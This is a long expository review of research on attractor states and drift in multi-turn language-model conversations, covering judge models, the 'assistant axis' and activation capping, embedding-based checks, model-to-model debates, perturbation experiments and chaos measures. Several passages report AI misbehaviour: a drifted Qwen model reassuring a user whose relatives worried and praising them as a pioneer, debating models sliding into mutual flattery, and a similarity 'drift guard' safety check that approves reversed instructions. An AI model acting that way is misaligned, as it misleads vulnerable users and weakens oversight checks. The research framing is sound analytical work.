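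Using a judge requires at least one extra model call per turn, plus human labelling to check its scores. The check matters because a judge can score one trait well and another very badly, as in Moore and colleagues' study. A judge that always scores slightly too high still gives a usable trend, but if its errors grow as the text gets stranger, the trend may come from the judge rather than the conversation.

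A judge also measures only what its instructions mention. One that scores flattery would miss that a conversation has settled into designing protocols. A five-level scale turns gradual change into sudden jumps, which is awkward for methods that detect small fluctuations.

To measure stance, Ko and Geiping had the debating model rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5 after each turn, with the whole conversation so far in its context. These ratings have to be kept out of the debate, or they become part of the input to later turns. Grok's replies as a supporter and as an opponent of a proposal came close together in the embedding, but its ratings stayed apart.

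### Activations and the assistant axis

The other three measurements use only the text. Activations can also reveal which character a model is playing, according to Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for a direction in each model's activations that separates its usual assistant persona from other characters. They found it as follows:

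1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role.
3. A judge model removed the replies that didn't play the role.
4. For each role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining replies.
5. They did the same for the model's ordinary replies, and subtracted the average of the roles it had fully played from this default average.

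The resulting direction is called the assistant axis. A turn's position is its average activation projected onto this axis, and a high value means that the model is close to its default persona. Principal component analysis of the roles gave nearly the same direction without using the default replies, which suggests that the axis is a real feature of how these models represent characters. Finding the axis takes about 330,000 replies per model, but measuring each turn afterward takes very little computation.

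Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation, to see which conversations move a model along the axis. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Before a model moved to a low position, the user had typically pressed it to reflect on its own nature, asked for a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress.

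The result for coding may hold only for short chats. *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in long coding sessions with AI agents, across 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models drifted almost immediately, others drifted after tens of steps, and one hardly drifted at all.

Whether the models drifted on their own is less clear. An embedding of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the model's next position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from one turn to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. If so, the drift looks more like a response to the user's messages than like an attractor. But the analysis pooled all four subjects, and an embedding easily distinguishes a coding question from a confession of grief, so much of the predictive power could come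 from differences between subjects. A better test would predict the position from the latest message and the previous position together, within one subject.

The same doubt applies to a case that Lu and colleagues say shows an "Assistant attractor". They told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, which moved it far from the assistant end. It returned after several ordinary how-to questions, and then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. The user's questions alone may have caused the return, so this case doesn't show that Qwen would have returned without them.

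Lu and colleagues also limited the movement directly, with a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, it replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on it and τ is the lowest position allowed. Take v to have length 1 and τ to be 5. An activation at position 7 stays as it is, because min(2, 0) is 0. One at position 2 has −3v subtracted, which moves it up to 5.

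In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. This figure was measured with prompts asking the model to play a harmful character, so it is weak evidence about gradual drift. The evidence on drift consists of a few case studies. In one, a user's relatives were worried about them, and uncapped Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality and praised them as a pioneer of a new kind of mind. With capping, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. But the researchers replayed the original user messages, so the simulated user could not react to the calmer replies.

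The axis also leaves out most of what happens inside the model. Together, all the directions that distinguish the roles accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat replies. The study also could not include the leading commercial models, because outsiders cannot access their activations.

### Closeness is neither truth nor safety

Real encoders are far more sophisticated than the word list in the tablets example, but they can make similar mistakes. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested a small modern encoder on 8,327 passages, each paired with a faithful rewrite and a near-copy containing a single false detail, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. The encoder placed the false copy closer to the original in 99.58% of cases, with an average similarity of 0.99 against 0.83 for the rewrite. The comparison was somewhat lopsided because the rewrites were about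 five times as long as the originals, but the false copies were closer on average even among the least expanded rewrites. After training designed to fix the problem, the encoder still placed the false copy closer about 70% of the time.

The same weakness has appeared in a working safety check. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a "drift guard" that was meant to flag a rewritten instruction if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A better threshold would hardly have helped, since the best possible one averaged 58% accuracy across changed and faithful rewrites, compared with 50% for guessing. Changed quantities were among the hardest cases to detect, so the tablets example is realistic.

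Encoders capture some of the difference in meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best encoders separated them fairly well, though with only ten pairs per condition. In ordinary text, a reversal usually changes one word and a paraphrase changes most of them, so the effect of wording outweighs the effect of meaning. Small rewordings, such as "a cat" for "the cat", barely move an embedding, which Tacheny counts as a strength, but the same property caused the guard to fail.

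Even a perfect measure of meaning could not distinguish a stable falsehood from a stable fact, which was Kaplanski's point about locked-in hallucinations. If one chatbot says ten times that Canberra is the capital of Australia and another says ten times that Sydney is, both paths stay at a single point. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes an encoder trained to recognise when two answers agree with each other on the facts. It correctly groups identical hallucinations together because they make the same claim.

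Position measured from activations doesn't reliably indicate harm either. Lu and colleagues moved Qwen along the axis by giving it different roles, then asked it harmful questions. Its position after the first turn correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Qwen was about equally far from the assistant when playing angels and demons, but it gave more harmful answers as a demon.

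Kaplanski suggests using retrieved documents, a fact-checker or a trusted reference answer as the outside standard for checking facts. For the tablets, the maximum dose printed on the packet would be enough.

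## Testing whether conversations end in the same places

Endpoint mapping is the most direct way to look for an attractor. Researchers start many conversations from different places, run each for a fixed number of turns, and record where it ends. If there is an attractor, the endpoints should lie close together. But two debates about zoos may end near each other because they share a topic, and some endpoints will be close by chance. A convincing map therefore has to show tighter clusters than topic or chance would produce.

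In *mapping llm attractor states*, DeepSeek V3's "sensual / embodied" cluster reflected the input conversations. But the cluster disappeared when the author repeated the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the model mattered too. Separating the model's influence from that of the input requires several models and many topics.

### Loops with a single model

In the simplest loops, a model rewrites its own last output, with no partner and no earlier turns in view. Wang and colleagues scored the two-step cycles in their paraphrasing loops with the formula

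τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

Here T(i) is the i-th version of the text. The distance d counts the characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, scaled to between 0 and 1. In one of their tests, a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, so a loop that produced new wording each time would score roughly 0.32, about half of Llama-3-70B's 0.60.

A text that never changed would also score 1, so τ alone can't distinguish a cycle from a fixed point. A grid of distances between all pairs of rounds is better evidence. Even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones, and the two groups differed.

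Wang and colleagues attribute the cycle to reversibility. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that favours a few wordings will tend to return to A. When they also showed the model the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps, as this explanation predicts. Other reversible tasks also gave high scores, such as 0.86 for polishing a text. Translating back and forth scored 0.87, but that loop alternates by design because each round switches the language.

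The cycles may be weaker in ordinary use. In each round, the software generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the cycle. The researchers also edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Because the edits were repeated every round, these results show how well the cycle withstands constant noise, not whether it recovers from a single disturbance.

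Each sentence also has its own cycle because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so the filibuster sentence never turns into one about music. The loops therefore have many small attractors. To map the basin of one, researchers would have to start from several wordings of the same sentence and check that they end in the same pair.

Tacheny looked for settling in meaning instead of wording. A cluster in this method is a stretch of consecutive rounds that meets three conditions:

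- **Similarity.** Each text has a calibrated similarity (the cosine translated into a human rating) of at least 0.8 to the one before.
- **Dispersion.** The text farthest from the stretch's average stays within a chosen limit of it. Dispersion is 1 minus the similarity between the two, and the limits were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.
- **Patience.** No more than two rounds in a row break either rule. The method leaves these rounds out as outliers.

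A loop is contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster, oscillatory if it keeps moving among a fixed set of clusters, and exploratory if it never settles. Tacheny's two loops used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and started from the same sentence about the power of music. When the prompt asked for more fluent wording, the similarity between consecutive texts stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original sentence levelled off near 0.75. When the prompt asked for a summary and then its negation, consecutive similarity mostly varied between 0.2 and 0.6, and no cluster formed at any limit. Tacheny classified the first loop as contractive and the second as exploratory, and never observed oscillation.

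But this method can't detect a fast oscillation. Suppose a loop alternates forever between two sentences whose similarity is 0.5. Every round breaks the first rule, so no cluster forms and the loop counts as exploratory, although it is a two-step cycle. Comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier, as Wang and colleagues did, would detect the cycle.

The fluency loop's wording did oscillate. In Tacheny's list of outputs, rounds 3 to 13 alternate strictly between the phrases "bridge cultural divides" and "transcend cultural boundaries". The phrases mean nearly the same thing, so the embeddings barely change. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a loop's wording can keep alternating after its meaning has settled.

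Calling this loop contractive overstates the evidence. Contraction means that different trajectories approach each other, and Tacheny ran this loop from only one starting point. The paper also reports that dispersion fell steadily, but with the tightest limit the five clusters had dispersions of 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080. The last cluster ended at round 47, so at that limit the loop doesn't meet the paper's definition of contractive.

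Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did vary the starting point. They passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, five times each, with six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

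end = I + s × start

Suppose texts of 200 characters end at 400, and texts of 1,000 characters end at 560. The slope s is 160/800, or 0.2, and the intercept I is 360. The attractor's position is the point on the line where the start and end lengths are equal, I/(1 − s), which is 450 characters. Its strength is 1 − s, or 0.8, where a strength of 1 would mean that the ending doesn't depend on the start.

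By this measure, every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Attraction was strongest when the models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties and quickly fell to nearly zero. Perez and colleagues also estimated the attractors' positions from the first 10 steps alone and judged by eye that they matched the results after 50 steps well. This is promising for early detection, but each estimate pools 100 chains, so it doesn't show where a particular conversation is heading.

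A straight-line fit can identify only one attractor, but positivity split into two peaks with the two Llama models. If half the chains ended at −0.9 and half at 0.9, regardless of where they started, the line would be flat and the formula would give a full-strength attractor at 0, where no chain had ended. Researchers should therefore look at the endpoints before summarising them.

### Debates between copies of one model

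Ko and Geiping applied endpoint mapping to their 20-turn debates. They told each model it was in an online discussion forum and usually gave it a side, for or against, on one of the 20 topics, such as zoos, tuition-free college or the four-day working week. They defined the endpoint as the topic-centred embedding of the final replies. For self-play, they averaged the endpoints of the two sides, leaving one endpoint per model and topic.

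Ko and Geiping measured how distinct the models' regions are with a basin separation score. This score is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance of the model's endpoints from their own centre. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. They interpret any score above 1 as a sign that the model remains distinct from the nearest other model.

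However, this score is practically always above 1. Suppose two models have exactly the same endpoints, at −1 and 1 on a line. Each endpoint has a squared distance of 1 from the centre. The four squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Two identical clusters therefore score 2, more than four of the eight models did. (A score can fall below 2 when the rival's endpoints are more tightly packed, as Gemini Flash's are.)

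The published figures still contain evidence that the regions differ. The score always equals

1 + (rival's spread + squared distance between the centres) / own spread

Nemotron's nearest neighbour is Gemini Flash. Their spreads are 0.375 and 0.072, which puts the squared distance between their centres at about 0.115. If the true centres were the same, chance alone would produce a squared distance of about 0.022 with 20 endpoints per model. So even Nemotron, which has the lowest score, seems to end conversations in a different place from Gemini Flash, though the two regions may overlap a great deal.

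Ko and Geiping also tested the clusters against chance by shuffling the labels 1,000 times. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. On a two-dimensional map of the endpoints, grouping by model scored 0.066 and grouping by topic scored −0.032. The score for models is low but well above what shuffling produced. The comparison with topics is unfair because centring had already subtracted each topic's average. The scores support the claim that models differ once topic is removed, but not that model matters more than topic.

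An attractor should also bring together conversations that start far apart, but five models' debates spread out in the full embedding, by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Opus. Six of the models have exactly the same spread at turn 1, 0.3132, so turn 1 was probably the opening message they all received. If so, the comparison is between short openings and full replies, which makes it weak evidence for or against attraction.

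### Debates between different models

Mixed-play shows whether a model keeps its usual endpoint when its partner has a different one. For a given topic, let a and b be the self-play endpoints of models A and B, and let a′ and b′ be their endpoints when they debate each other. Ko and Geiping's main measures are:

- **Pair contraction** = 1 − |a′ − b′| / |a − b|. This is how much closer together the two models end than they do in self-play.
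- **Partnerward pull** on A = (a′ − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|². This is how far A moves along the line towards B's endpoint, as a fraction of the whole distance.
- **Off-axis drift** of A = |(a′ − a) − pull × (b − a)| / |b − a|. This is how far A moves away from that line, on the same scale.

Suppose a is (0, 0), b is (4, 0) and a′ is (1, 1). Model A has moved 1 unit along the 4-unit line from a to b, so the pull on A is 0.25. It has also moved 1 unit sideways, so its off-axis drift is 0.25. If b′ is (2, 1), the pull on B is 0.5. The models end 1 unit apart instead of 4, a contraction of 75%. The dominance of A over B is the pull on B minus the pull on A, which is 0.25 here.

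Contraction averaged 23.6% over 17 pairs. It was highest, at 68.0%, for the pair GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and slightly negative for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping rightly measured each topic separately. Averaging each model's endpoints over all topics first would have raised the average contraction to 44.0% and reversed the direction of dominance in seven pairs.

Even 23.6% may overstate the influence, because the replies a′ and b′ come from the same conversation and share its examples and details, while a and b come from separate conversations. A fairer test would run each mixed debate twice and compare A's endpoint in one run with B's in the other.

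The pull on Claude Haiku averaged 0.266, the lowest of the seven models in mixed-play, and the pull on GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665, the highest. GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one pair, with another small OpenAI model, which is too little evidence to call it malleable in general. The result for Haiku is better supported because it had five partners, four of which moved clearly more towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards them. The difference with the fifth, Qwen 3.5, was too small to tell which model moved more.

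Random variation alone can produce a positive pull. Suppose model A usually ends at (0, 0) and its partner at (4, 0), and A also ends at (0, 0) in the mixed debate because its partner has no effect on it. If A's self-play run happened to end at (0, 2), the formula would give a pull of 4/20, or 0.2. It would also give 0.2 if the run ended at (0, −2). In 384 dimensions, nearly all random variation is perpendicular to the line between the two models' endpoints, as it is here, so even a model unaffected by its partner would show a positive pull on average. This error should be largest for models whose endpoints vary most. Haiku's endpoints vary a lot and Gemini Flash's vary least, yet the pull on Gemini Flash (0.540) was twice the pull on Haiku, so random variation probably doesn't explain Haiku's resistance.

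Ko and Geiping estimated a baseline for off-axis drift by replacing the mixed-play endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint on another topic. The observed drift averaged 0.817, compared with 0.752 for the baseline. Most of the drift is therefore ordinary variation between topics, though chance is unlikely to explain the small excess. The same substitution, preferably with a second self-play run on the same topic, would give a baseline for pull.

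The judge model's trait scores make the influence easier to interpret. Trait transfer is a model's average score with a given partner minus its average in self-play. On a scale from 0 to 1, models scored 0.151 higher for commenting on the conversation itself when paired with Claude Haiku, and 0.116 higher for flattery when paired with Gemini Flash Lite. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two had tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too. When Gemini debated school uniforms with GPT-4o mini, the two ended up exchanging compliments and hardly mentioned uniforms.

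Haiku interrupted a self-reinforcing pattern, at least at first, while Gemini and GPT-4o mini strengthened one. A measure of pull alone would not distinguish interrupting a pattern from strengthening it.

### Endpoints, style and rest

The final replies might cluster only because each model has its own way of writing. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a single reply, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy, which stayed above 90% even after another model paraphrased or translated the replies. Replies would therefore differ by model at turn 1, before a conversation had time to settle.

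The classifier learned from 10,000 replies per model, so it could detect much subtler differences than a plain embedding. Even so, the objection is serious. To answer it, researchers would have to measure the separation between models at every turn, not just at the end. If the separation grows, the conversations are adding something to the models' initial style. Perez and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their chains, and in most cases the texts' properties moved further and further from what they were after the first step. For example, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama-3-8B at the first step of one task, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic.

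The debates contain similar evidence. Comments on the conversation itself made up 6.5% of Claude Haiku's argumentative moves in the first three turns and 47.6% in the last three. For GPT-4o mini, the share of social filler such as thanks rose from 1.5% to 50.6%. A fixed style would have been visible from the start, so these patterns developed over the 20 turns. Each model may just behave this way when it runs out of arguments, but the behavior could still be an attractor if the model would return to it after an interruption.

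A conversation also may not have settled by the last of its 20 turns. Ko and Geiping found that the debates kept drifting away from their original topics throughout, so at least one aspect of them was still changing at the turn limit. In contrast, the Olmo snapshot in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* that fell into exact two-message loops did so by turn 11 at the latest and repeated them without a break for at least 19 turns. For conversations that don't repeat exactly, researchers could check whether the movement from turn to turn shrinks, and whether the position at turn 20 predicts the position at turn 100.

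Ko and Geiping's controls, including repeats with different random seeds, rule out some simpler explanations. Copies of a model that argued for and against the same proposal ended close together, so the regions don't just reflect the assigned side. Ko and Geiping also repeated the analysis with an encoder that produces 768 numbers per text instead of 384. The pair with the most contraction and the pair with the least stayed the same, so the pattern doesn't depend on one encoder.

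These controls make it likely that each model's debates tend towards a recognisable kind of ending. Kaplanski disturbed simpler loops, but Ko and Geiping never disturbed a debate, so we don't yet know whether the ending is stable. A useful follow-up would take a debate that has turned into mutual thanks, insert a sharp factual objection, and let it run for another 50 turns.

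## Testing stability by disturbing a conversation

An attractor draws a conversation back after a small disturbance, so the direct way to test for one is to disturb the conversation. Researchers let the conversation settle into a pattern, insert some text, let it continue, and compare the result with an undisturbed run from the same opening. If both runs end in the same pattern, the pattern has survived that insertion. Sampling can also make two runs diverge, so the test needs a second undisturbed run to show how often this happens.

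Kaplanski ran this test on GPT-4o mini, mostly in loops of 30 steps:

1. Run the loop twice from the same opening text without interfering. These runs are the controls, A and B.
2. Start a third run, Z, from the same opening, and insert text at step 15.
3. At each step, embed the last 4,000 characters of the context. Then sort the points from all the runs into 12 regions with K-means, a standard method that groups points around a chosen number of centres.
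4. Compare the regions in which Z, A and B end.

Kaplanski separates several outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- **Raw switching** is how often Z and A end in different regions.
- **The stochastic floor** is how often A and B end in different regions.
- **Net switching** is raw switching minus the stochastic floor.
- **Escape** is how often Z changes region at the insertion and ends outside the region it was in before.
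- **Persistence** is how often Z changes region at the insertion and ends in the region where it landed.

Suppose that control A ends in region 3. Four disturbed runs might go like this:

| Region before insertion | Just after | At the end | Raw switch | Escape | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | no | no | no |
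| 3 | 3 | 5 | yes | no | no |

Raw switching includes the last run, even though the insertion had no visible effect at the time and ordinary drift could have taken the run to region 5.

### How much text redirects a loop

In the main experiment, the model kept continuing a text, and the software appended each continuation to the context. The inserted passages came from late in other runs of the same loop, so they read like plausible continuations. Kaplanski tried eight lengths, with 200 runs at each. These are some of the results:

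| Tokens inserted | Raw switching | Net switching (points) | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

A disturbance of about 40 tokens, or two sentences, made half of the runs end in a different region from their twins. Three ways of fitting the curve gave halfway points of 36, 41 and 52 tokens, but the 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 242. The experiment used only five families of opening texts, which may respond very differently from one another. In a smaller pilot, a 200-token disturbance switched nine of ten runs with philosophical openings and three of ten with creative-writing openings.

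The stochastic floor was 34.7%, so much of this switching would have happened without the disturbance. Kaplanski's margin of about four points either way is too narrow, because the calculation counts every pair of controls twice. Subtracting the floor leaves an effect of at most 32 points.

The net effect of 32 points understates the insertion's influence, because with a floor of 35% it could never exceed 65 points. Suppose the insertion is certain to redirect a share r of the runs, and the rest switch at the 35% floor rate. The raw switching rate is then r + (1 − r) × 0.35, and a raw rate of 67% gives an r of about 0.49. The 400 inserted tokens may therefore have redirected about half of the runs.

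The content of the insertion also mattered. In pilots with 50 runs per condition, plausible continuations switched 54% of runs, an off-topic paragraph 24% and a string of random words 18%. The last two rates are below the 35% floor, possibly because the pilots used different regions and had a lower floor. The pilot tables list 0% for undisturbed runs, but that can't be the floor either. It probably comes from comparing each control with itself. Every experiment therefore needs its own pairs of undisturbed runs to measure its floor.

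Most displacements didn't last. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs (34.5%) changed region at the insertion. Of these, 32 ended in the region where they had landed, 13 returned to the old one and 24 moved on to a third. Persistence, the share of all runs that ended in the new region, was therefore 16%, and escape, the share that ended outside the old one, was 28%. Kaplanski gives 36% for escape, which must come from a different analysis because it exceeds the share of runs that changed region at the insertion.

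These rates also depend on how one defines the regions, though persistence at 400 tokens stayed below half under every definition. It was 10% with four regions instead of 12, and 39.5% with HDBSCAN, a method that finds dense clusters without a preset number of them. In undisturbed loops of this kind, HDBSCAN found only two large clusters, so some of the switches between the 12 regions may be movements within a single basin. When Kaplanski embedded only the latest reply instead of the last 4,000 characters, persistence was 27%.

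### What the memory rule changes

Kaplanski repeated the main experiment with longer insertions and the full history instead of only the last 12,000 characters. Escape was 53% with 400-token insertions and between 74% and 79% with insertions of 1,500 tokens or more. Persistence was 29% at 400 tokens and did not pass 50% until 1,500 tokens, when it was 51%.

Kaplanski's explanation is that the bounded loop loses the inserted text within 10 to 15 steps and then drifts back. This is hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. Each reply had about 600 characters, so the 14 replies after the insertion added about 8,400. A 400-token passage has perhaps 1,600 characters, so all of it should still have been within the last 12,000 characters at the end of the run. The software would have cut text from the start of the run instead.

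The two experiments also differed just after the insertion, when memory could not yet have had an effect because the last 4,000 characters are the same under either rule. At 400 tokens, 34.5% of runs changed region at that moment with bounded memory, compared with 68% with full history. Kaplanski probably drew the regions separately for each experiment, which could produce such a gap. Among the runs that changed region, nearly the same share stayed in the new region, 46% with bounded memory and 43% with full history.

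It's still plausible that a longer memory makes a displacement last longer, but these numbers don't show it. A fairer comparison would use one set of regions for both rules. It would also test bounded memory with more than 400 tokens, which Kaplanski didn't do.

With full history, persistence behaved strangely at high doses. It was 51% at 1,500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and 41% at 3,000, so the middle value was 14 points below the average of its neighbours. Kaplanski first suspected the inserted texts, since the longest ones joined passages from several runs. Repeating a single passage instead gave almost the same dip. (It did make escape less common, at 54–58%, perhaps because the model recovers more easily from one repeated message than from many different ones.)

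The lag of the 4,000-character window explained about half of the dip, which fell to 6.5 points when Kaplanski recorded the landing region three steps later. When Kaplanski instead kept the original regions and extended the runs by 50 steps, persistence at 2,000 tokens rose from 31% to 46%, while the neighbouring values changed much less. This shrank the dip to 4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero with 100 runs per dose. Some runs that were outside their landing region at step 29 were inside it later, so the dip came mostly from stopping the runs too early rather than from a property of the attractors.

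The memory rule has a much clearer effect in loops that replace the context at each step. Kaplanski tested two of these, one that paraphrased the text and one that summarised and then negated it. The inserted text replaced the model's output, which becomes the whole of the next context in these loops, so the test restarted each loop from a new point. Even random words switched 100% of runs, but this figure doesn't measure whether the loops resist a disturbance.

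In a second version, the model saw the inserted text while writing one reply, but only the reply went into the next context. With 50 runs per condition, raw switching was as follows:

| Loop | 80 tokens written into the context | 80 tokens shown once | 200 tokens written into the context | 200 tokens shown once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue, append | 54% | 40% | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, replace | 92% | 32% | 98% | 18% |
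| Summarise and negate, replace | 90% | 18% | 92% | 12% |

Most of the apparent fragility disappeared in the replacing loops. Kaplanski points out that software that periodically replaces a long history with a summary has the same weakness. If an outsider's text gets into the summary, the earlier state is lost, however stable it would otherwise have been.

The dialogue loops, in which one model played both a curious user and a helpful assistant, come closest to an ordinary chat. An off-topic insertion of 5 tokens switched 62% of runs. In the test of longer insertions, the rate was 70% at 20 tokens and 58% at 400. Kaplanski concludes that dialogue is easy to redirect, but the rate didn't rise consistently with the length of the insertion, so the insertions may not have caused the switches. The 35% floor comes from the continuation loop, so it may not apply to dialogue. If undisturbed dialogues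 differ from each other 60% of the time, the insertions may have had almost no effect.

Kaplanski also reports that dialogues become harder to redirect as they go on, citing a drop in switching from 78% for insertions at step 15 to 52% for insertions at step 25. But the later insertions had only four steps to take effect, while the earlier ones had 14. An experiment would have to allow the same number of steps after each insertion to show that dialogues become harder to redirect.

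### How fast twins separate

Counting region changes shows whether two runs separated, but not how quickly. A Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which two nearby trajectories move apart or together. If the gap between them starts at d_0 and is d_n after n turns, the estimate is

λ = (1/n) ln(d_n/d_0)

A gap that grows from 0.01 to 0.08 in six turns gives λ = (1/6) ln 8, or about 0.35 per turn, which means the gap doubles every two turns. If it shrank from 0.08 to 0.01 in six turns, λ would be about −0.35 and the twins would be converging, as they do near a stable fixed point.

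A deterministic system is chaotic if its trajectories stay within a bounded region, never settle into a repeating cycle, and have a positive exponent. Farid recounts that Lorenz found this sensitivity to starting conditions in a simple model of the atmosphere in 1963, and that it limits how far ahead the weather can be predicted, however accurate the starting data are. In the example above, halving the initial error adds only two more turns of useful prediction.

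The formula applies only while the gap is small. A gap of 0.01 that doubles every two turns reaches 0.64 after 12 turns, and it must soon stop growing because cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) can't exceed 2. Including the later turns would then pull the estimate towards zero, so a conversation may provide only a dozen useful measurements.

Another problem with text is that the smallest possible change is one token. Kaplanski therefore measured how the spread among several runs from the same opening changes over time. If the variance of their embeddings quadruples in ten steps, the typical distance between them doubles, and the growth rate is (1/10) ln 2, or about 0.07 per step. Kaplanski calls this rate "Lyapunov-like" because sampling noise also contributes to the spread. Each opening had only three runs, and the test for attractors counted any rate up to 0.015 late in a run as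 contraction, so a slowly growing spread could pass.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) feeds the model's output back as continuous numbers instead of a chosen token. In one such loop with a small Qwen model, the most probable token repeated the same seven-step cycle throughout a run of 2,000 steps. The text would have looked perfectly repetitive, but the Lyapunov exponent was positive, at 0.091 per step, so the underlying numbers were chaotic. Ordinary chatbots discard those numbers when they choose each token, so their repetition loops need not be chaotic.

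### Chaos in a model's reasoning

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos in a small DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They removed sampling noise by always picking the most probable token. Then they changed the prompt's token embeddings by tiny random amounts and followed the activations of the disturbed and undisturbed runs.

In roughly 90% of pairs, both runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank, which gave a negative exponent. At some point, two candidate tokens had such similar scores that the tiny difference between the runs changed which one was chosen. After that, the runs processed different text and separated quickly.

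The gap grew in jumps, so a smooth exponential curve fitted it poorly, and Jaca and colleagues conclude that they can't give a reliable overall exponent. They propose instead counting the tokens until the two runs first differ. This is a sensible measure of sensitivity, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. One run might write "so" where the other writes "therefore" and then reach the same answer.

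The disturbances were also about the size of rounding errors. Their total size was 0.00025 to 0.0005, and Jaca and colleagues put the rounding step for typical activations at about 0.0005. Differences this small also arise in normal use. Jaca and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the way a server groups requests can change a model's output even when the software always picks the top token.

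To find out what carries the disturbance forward, they limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to:

- With a window of one token, the disturbance couldn't spread, and the runs never separated.
- With very small windows, they separated almost at once.
- With medium windows, they never separated. The model produced identical tokens until these filled the window, and by then the disturbed prompt was out of reach.
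- With large windows, the prompt stayed within reach, and the runs separated after a delay.

A hidden difference disappears once the model can no longer attend to it, unless it has already changed a token. In textbook chaos, two copies of a system start in different states and then follow the same rule with the same inputs. The large-window result differs because the altered prompt continues to influence every later token.

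Jaca and colleagues next used Jacobians to investigate which parts of the model amplify a disturbance. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how much each output of a component changes when each input changes slightly. Its largest singular value is the greatest factor by which the component can stretch a tiny disturbance. If a component doubles disturbances in one direction and halves them in another, this value is 2.

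They found that two kinds of component can stretch disturbances. The largest singular value was above 1 in every layer for both the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and attention, which moves information between tokens. For attention, this value grew roughly with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long would roughly double the maximum stretch.

Normalisation counteracts this by dividing each token's activations by their overall size. If earlier components have inflated the activations, it shrinks the disturbance by the same factor. It also removes the part of the disturbance that only makes the activations larger or smaller. Residual connections, which add each block's input back to its output, then carry the remaining disturbance forward.

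Large singular values don't prove that a disturbance grows through the whole model. Suppose that one layer doubles the first direction and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a largest singular value of 2, but together they leave every disturbance at its original size. A Lyapunov exponent has to be calculated from the product of the Jacobians:

λ = (1/n) ln(largest singular value of J_n × … × J_1)

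Jaca and colleagues partly addressed this by following actual small disturbances through complete layers. The disturbances grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. The Jacobian and layer results also held for a second model, Phi-4-mini. These results explain how a model can amplify a small difference while producing one token, but they don't measure growth from one token to the next, because choosing the top token either erases a small difference in the scores or turns it into a different token.

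### Chaos in group deliberation

Groups of models add another feedback loop, because each member reads what the others have written. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studied committees of five models that discussed policy questions for 20 rounds. In each round, every member wrote an argument and gave numerical preferences for three options. The researchers averaged the members' preferences and measured the average distance D(t) between committees after round t. They estimated λ as the slope of ln D(t) from round 3 to round 20.

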